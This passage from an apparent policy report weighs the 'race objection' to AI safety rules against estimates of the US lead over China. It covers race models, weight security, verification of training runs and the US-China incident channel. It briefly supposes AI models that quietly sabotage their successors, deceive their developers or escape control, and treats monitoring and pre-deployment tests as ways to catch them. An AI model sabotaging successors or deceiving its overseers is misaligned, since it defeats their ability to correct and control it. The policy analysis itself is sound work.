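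According to *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which looked only at hacking skill, found that the leading downloadable models performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. But the British and American institutes still found a wide gap when they tested a newer Chinese model together. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack, while the best American models averaged 28.5. In a separate test with 41 known software flaws, Kimi K3 never took full control of the program, while the best models did so for an average of 20 flaws.

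Some estimates make the lead look much smaller. According to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*, Bloomberg Intelligence found Chinese models only 3% behind on one benchmark, down from 15% earlier in the year. Caixin Global (2026) gives a gap of 2.7%, from Stanford University's AI Index. These percentages don't convert into months, because when the best models score close to full marks, a model several months behind can score only a few points lower.

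Even estimates in months depend on the method. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* explains that companies release models in jumps, so a Chinese model's score usually falls between those of two American models. An analyst can measure the gap from the American model just above it, from the one just below it, or from a smooth line through all the American models. The choice of method can change the estimate considerably. Epoch AI's four-month gap for downloadable models corresponds to eight points on its index, but at the 14 points a year it says the frontier has gained since September 2024, eight points would take nearly seven months.

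| Estimate | Comparison | Lead in months | Share that a loss of 2.4 months uses up |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the American frontier | 8 | 30% |
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models since 2023 | 7 on average | 34% |
| 80,000 Hours | Best Chinese and American models | 6.5 | 37% |
| UK AISI | Downloadable and closed models, hacking only | 4 to 7 | 34% to 60% |
| Epoch AI | Downloadable and closed models since January 2026 | 4 on average | 60% |

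If a rule slowed US research by 10% for two years, the United States would still be ahead on all of these estimates, though by only 1.6 months on the shortest. A 30% slowdown over the same period would set it back 7.2 months, which is longer than most of the estimated leads. So the size of the lead is a good argument against a long, steep slowdown by one country, but a poor one against security checks or incident reports.

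These estimates cover only released models. METR puts the gap between American companies' internal and public models at two months. If Chinese companies release their best models immediately, which outsiders can't confirm, counting that gap would increase an American lead of 6.5 months to 8.5.

American export controls and a crackdown on distillation could also widen the lead to nine months, according to Ahmed's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026). But Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University calls the gap "narrow and fragile" in The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). The same article shows how quickly rankings change, with Kimi K3 falling from third in the world in July to ninth by mid-September.

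### The questions applied to the four dangers

Whether the race objection applies can depend on how strict a measure is, so most dangers have two rows in this table, one for a mild measure and one for a strict one.

| Danger | Measure | Binds the rival? | Slows the developer? | Gain even if the rival does nothing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights | Security against criminals and insiders | No, but makes copying harder for it | Slightly | Yes |
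| Theft of weights | Security against states | No, but makes copying harder for it | Considerably | Yes, if a state is likely to steal the model |
| Accidents in testing | Isolating and monitoring tests | No | Slightly | Yes |
| Internal models | Monitoring and reports to a regulator | Only if it has a presence in the territory | Slightly | Yes |
| Internal models | A cap on the pace of automated AI research | No | Yes, on purpose | Only if the cap prevents a loss of control |
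| Military programmes | Testing for reliability | Partly, through the law of war | Somewhat | Yes |
| Military programmes | Giving up a kind of weapon | Only by agreement | Not in research, but the army loses an option | Seldom |

**Theft.** Thieves ignore security rules, and American law can't impose them on Chinese companies. But the rules still affect Chinese rivals, because a company that can't copy an American model has to build its own. Rivals do copy where they can. On 8 September, according to The Korea Times, the FBI and two other American agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious and targeted" distillation of American models. Distillation shows demand for a shortcut, though it isn't theft of weights.

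Protection against leading state hackers is far more burdensome than lower levels of security. Suppose it slows research by 5%, a loss of 1.2 months over two years, and theft of the newest model would erase the whole 6.5-month lead. Strict security then protects more of the lead than it loses, on average, if it cuts the chance of such a theft over the two years by more than 18 percentage points. But a stolen copy doesn't give the rival the chips and staff to build the next model. If the theft were worth only three months, the security would have to cut the chance by 40 points. Both sides of this trade-off affect the lead, so someone who cares only about winning the race should still want a good deal of security.

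An American rule on testing wouldn't bind a Chinese developer with no business in America, so the United States has to judge the rule by its effects at home. The delays at OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in show that accidents also slow developers down. A rule that prevented one complete two-week stop every two years would be worthwhile even if it slowed research by 2%. OpenAI could probably have caught the problem with less delay by using monitoring software it already had.

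A developer may never pay for the harm it causes abroad, which is a reason to have a rule rather than leave the matter to companies. But part of the benefit of the rule goes to foreigners, and a government that thinks only of the race won't count that part.

Monitoring internal models costs little because software can do most of it, and companies already write summaries for California. It also benefits the developer directly, because a company whose model had quietly sabotaged its successor would have to find the fault and retrain. The answers to all three questions are different for a cap on the pace of research or a ban on a kind of weapon. Both are hard enough to need their own argument, which I don't make here.

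International humanitarian law binds both the Chinese and American armies, although each reviews its own weapons. Testing weapons takes time, but an army benefits from having weapons that work, and American agencies are already required to test them. Giving up a weapon doesn't benefit an army in this way unless the weapon is unreliable or likely to start a war by accident.

### What race models add

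*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses game theory to model when teams competing to build the first very powerful AI cut corners on safety. Each team has a level of skill and chooses how many precautions to take. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus precautions wins. The fewer precautions the winner took, the more likely a disaster that ruins everyone. The model also includes "enmity", which measures how much a team minds losing to a rival that builds the AI safely, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as a disaster).

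When two teams know each other's skill, the leader can take precautions only up to its lead divided by the enmity before the laggard races. Suppose complete safety uses up one unit of skill, the lead is 0.2 and the enmity is 0.8. If the leader takes precautions of 0.5, the laggard can win by taking just under 0.3, which gives it almost a 30% chance of a safe victory. If the laggard holds back, the leader builds a safe AI half the time, but the laggard values that a fifth as much as its own safe victory. Holding back is therefore worth only 0.1 to the laggard, compared with almost 0.3 for racing, so it races. The leader can prevent this only by cutting its precautions to 0.25, which leaves a 75% chance of disaster.

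The leader could double its precautions if its lead doubled to 0.4 or if enmity halved to 0.4. People who hold the race objection usually discuss only the lead. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, said of a Chinese lead that "nothing else would matter", according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*. In the model, that belief puts enmity close to its maximum, which leaves the least room for precautions.

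The race model assumes there is a single prize and that precautions only hurt a company's chance of winning it. Real companies can release better AI models next month, and some precautions, such as securing the model weights, protect a company's lead. The race model therefore fits a cap on research better than security measures.

The New Indian Express also describes a newer model from the Belgian university KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In one of its four outcomes, called "Subversion", the leader pauses while the laggard sprints to catch up. In the model, the laggard stops sprinting once it expects a catastrophe to do it more harm, and cutting off its chips doesn't have the same effect. This would make sharing accident evidence with Beijing more useful than the race objection suggests, though nobody has measured how much harm Chinese leaders expect from a catastrophe.

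In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue against the objection while accepting its premise that the first state to build a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, might gain decisive military power. They argue that this prospect would give a rival strong reason to attack before that happened, that the developer might lose control of the system, and that whoever did control it could threaten democracy at home. They conclude that the two powers face a trust dilemma, in which each would prefer that both hold back but will race if it expects the other to.

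Whether they are right depends largely on how likely racing is to end in disaster. Suppose a state values a safe victory at 10 points, a joint pause at 4 and a disaster at −10. If the rival pauses, racing on alone is better than joining the pause only if the chance of disaster is below 30%. If a disaster is valued at −100, the limit falls to about 5%. Someone who thinks the chance is close to zero will want to race whatever the rival does. A trust dilemma is also still dangerous when neither side trusts the other, so the argument shows why an agreement would be worth having but not how to reach one.

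Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, think states might restrain each other without an agreement. If one state sought dominance through AI, its rivals could sabotage the project, first with cyberattacks on its training runs and as a last resort with strikes on its data centres. The expectation of sabotage would deter states from trying. This threat could reach a secret internal model or a defence laboratory, where no market rule can. But a rival would have to notice the project in time and tell it apart from ordinary research. Otherwise it may act too late to stop the project, or start a war over a harmless system. A nuclear power usually knows when missiles have hit it, but no state has an equally clear sign that another country's AI has become dangerous.

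### The hardest cases

The race objection is strongest against a cap on automated AI research, because the cap would deliberately slow only the country that adopted it. If AI does speed up AI research, an early lead could grow very quickly, so each lost month would set that country back more than the last. A cap that halved the speed of research for a year would use up six months, nearly the whole lead. The country also couldn't see whether its rival was doing the same research in secret. The benefit at home would depend on how likely uncapped research is to go wrong, which experts disagree about.

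Good replies to the race objection weaken it but don't remove it. AI research needs chips to run experiments as well as clever models, and 80,000 Hours estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much AI computing power as China. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told a House committee in written testimony that Chinese policymakers aim to spread AI through industry and public services, not to build an AI that matches people at everything. If so, China may not be running the race that the objection describes. But plans can change, and Chan also says that the Chinese security services have long wanted AI for their own purposes.

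A government could also impose a rule less strict than a cap. Suppose a company builds six successive models a year, and a rule requires a week of tests before each model helps to train the next. If research stopped completely during the tests, the company would lose 12 weeks, or 2.8 months, over two years. If staff kept working with the previous model, it would lose much less. The tests would give the company some chance of finding a sabotaged or deceptive model before that model passed its faults to the next. The company should want this for its own sake, because it would gain little by winning the race with a model it can't control.

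In military work, the objection is that an army that needs a person to approve each shot may lose to one that doesn't, especially when jamming cuts the link between the operator and the drone. No benefit at home would make up for losing a war. It is fair to reply, as Anthropic did, that today's models are too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons, so a ban would give up little for now. But that reply will stop holding as the models improve. The reply is stronger for nuclear weapons, where a mistake by either side could destroy both, and the American and Chinese presidents agreed in 2024 that people should control any decision to use them. For most other weapons, I don't think a one-sided ban can withstand the objection.

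### The calls to slow down, and their opponents

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, accepts a large part of the race objection. He argues that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models", but wants democracies to slow down only as far as their lead over China allows. His plan has three steps, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. Independent evaluators would work inside each company, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to unchecked progress, and governments would then seek an agreement that included China. The companies would probably need an exemption from competition law to agree on limits. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI endorsed the plan within two days.

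Amodei hopes that slowing down could buy "even an extra year or two" before models become critically dangerous, but democracies' lead over China is probably between four and eight months. For them to gain a year, either the lead has to grow a great deal or China has to slow down as well. Amodei wants tighter controls on chips and distillation to widen the lead, and The New Indian Express objects that he is asking the United States to slow down and pull further ahead at once.

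Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, doubts that any lead would be enough for the United States to feel able to slow down. Her *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* describes asking people in Washington how far ahead the country would have to be, and getting no clear answer. She thinks they treat Chinese strengths in other fields as a sign that China is about to catch up, although these strengths do little for the most capable models. For example, China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States but lacks the advanced chips to use it on. Her argument offers a good test of sincerity, which is whether a person who says the lead is too short for a rule can name a lead that would make the rule acceptable.

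Trump rejected the idea within three days of the essay, calling fear of AI a "hoax" and asking when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them, according to The New Indian Express. *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) takes his side. China's state-run Global Times also criticized the plan, calling it an attempt to curb Chinese AI through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies", according to *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* (Alberto).

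Other critics distrust Anthropic or doubt a premise of the race objection. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is winning and preparing to sell shares to the public, and he doesn't want the industry to police itself. A speed limit that the leading companies agreed among themselves would also tend to keep them in the lead. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but he finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks how a small advantage in the best model would turn into military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances matter too. This challenges the race objection's fourth premise, that being ahead matters a great deal, which the objection's defenders have mostly taken for granted.

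In November, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which sets out principles for legislation. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi says Amodei means these principles as a minimum and opposes a broad federal ban on stricter state laws. The blogger considers even Anthropic's idea of responsible practice far too weak.

### What could take the market's place

A regulator can refuse to let a model be sold in its market, and a hidden model becomes visible when it is offered for sale. Between states, a reciprocal promise could replace the threat of a refused sale, because each side would keep its limits only as long as the other did. States would need inspections to find hidden models.

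Arms control gives some idea of how far this can go. The 1963 test ban covered nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water. It left out underground tests because other countries could not reliably detect them from a distance. Amodei cites the SALT agreements of the 1970s as a model for a limit on AI that improves itself. The New Indian Express replies that SALT capped missiles, which satellites can count, whereas a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where an AI is answering users' questions.

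Large training runs are harder to hide than small ones. If an advanced chip does 10^15 useful operations a second, a run of 10^27 operations would keep about 116,000 chips busy for 100 days, which would take a very large building and a great deal of electricity. A run of 10^25, the EU's threshold, would need about 1,160 chips for the same time, and a country could hide those in an ordinary office block. An agreement on the largest runs is therefore much easier to check than one on everything the AI Act covers.

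*What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a way to check training runs without monitoring all of them. Chips would occasionally save a copy of the weights they were using, developers would keep records of each run, and inspectors would check a sample of chips against those records. If a country secretly used 1% of its declared chips for a forbidden run, inspectors who examined 300 at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one that was used for it. This works only for chips the inspectors know about, so someone also has to track where chips go after the factory sells them.

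*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) found that states could eventually check rules on large-scale AI through six largely independent methods. Some rely on security features in the chips or on separate monitoring devices attached to them, and others on people, such as whistleblowers. Anyone breaking the rules would have to evade several methods at once. But engineers have yet to build or properly test much of the equipment, so this is more a research programme than a system diplomats could agree to next year.

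Two problems look harder. The first is that companies now do much of their training after the large initial run. Qian cites an estimate that this later work would take 55% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined computing power by late 2026, up from about 5% in early 2024, while the share for initial runs would fall from 67% to 7%. In the later stages a model produces a great deal of text and learns from the results, which looks much like serving customers. An inspector who counts only huge initial runs would miss most of the work. The second problem is that a clever new training method needs few chips and may leave no trace outside the company.

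Secrecy is the other problem, because a government that has just ordered strict security won't want Chinese officials near its servers. Inspectors could in principle use sealed devices that reveal only whether a rule has been kept, but both sides would have to trust whoever made the devices. Armies would object to inspection even more, so an agreement would probably have to begin with declared civilian data centres and leave out military ones, as the AI Act does. Amodei's list of possible deals with China begins with a ban on using AI to make biological weapons and ends with a full pause.

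### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

The US and Chinese governments have started with much less than inspection. After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, they announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for warning each other about incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets the two announcements side by side. They match closely, except that the American one uses "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, where the Chinese one uses "AI". Xi said that AI must always stay under human control. Before the summit, Trump had written that he wanted to leave the subject "exactly where it is", according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

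*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quotes Bessent as saying in November that the two sides expected to exchange good practice on testing advanced models "before their release". Taken literally, that leaves out any model that a company never releases. The incident channel is more promising for the dangers in this report, because a training accident can trigger a warning even if nobody has sold anything. But on 17 November EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither side had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. Nothing either government has announced would limit research or let inspectors in.

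Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks this may be close to the most that US-China relations allow. According to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, he said China is near enough to believe it can catch up, which makes any cooperation harder. Chan expects the two sides to focus on serious harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need domestic systems that require big AI companies to report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one warns the other. Washington can't pass on a warning it never received, and so far only state laws require American companies to make such reports.
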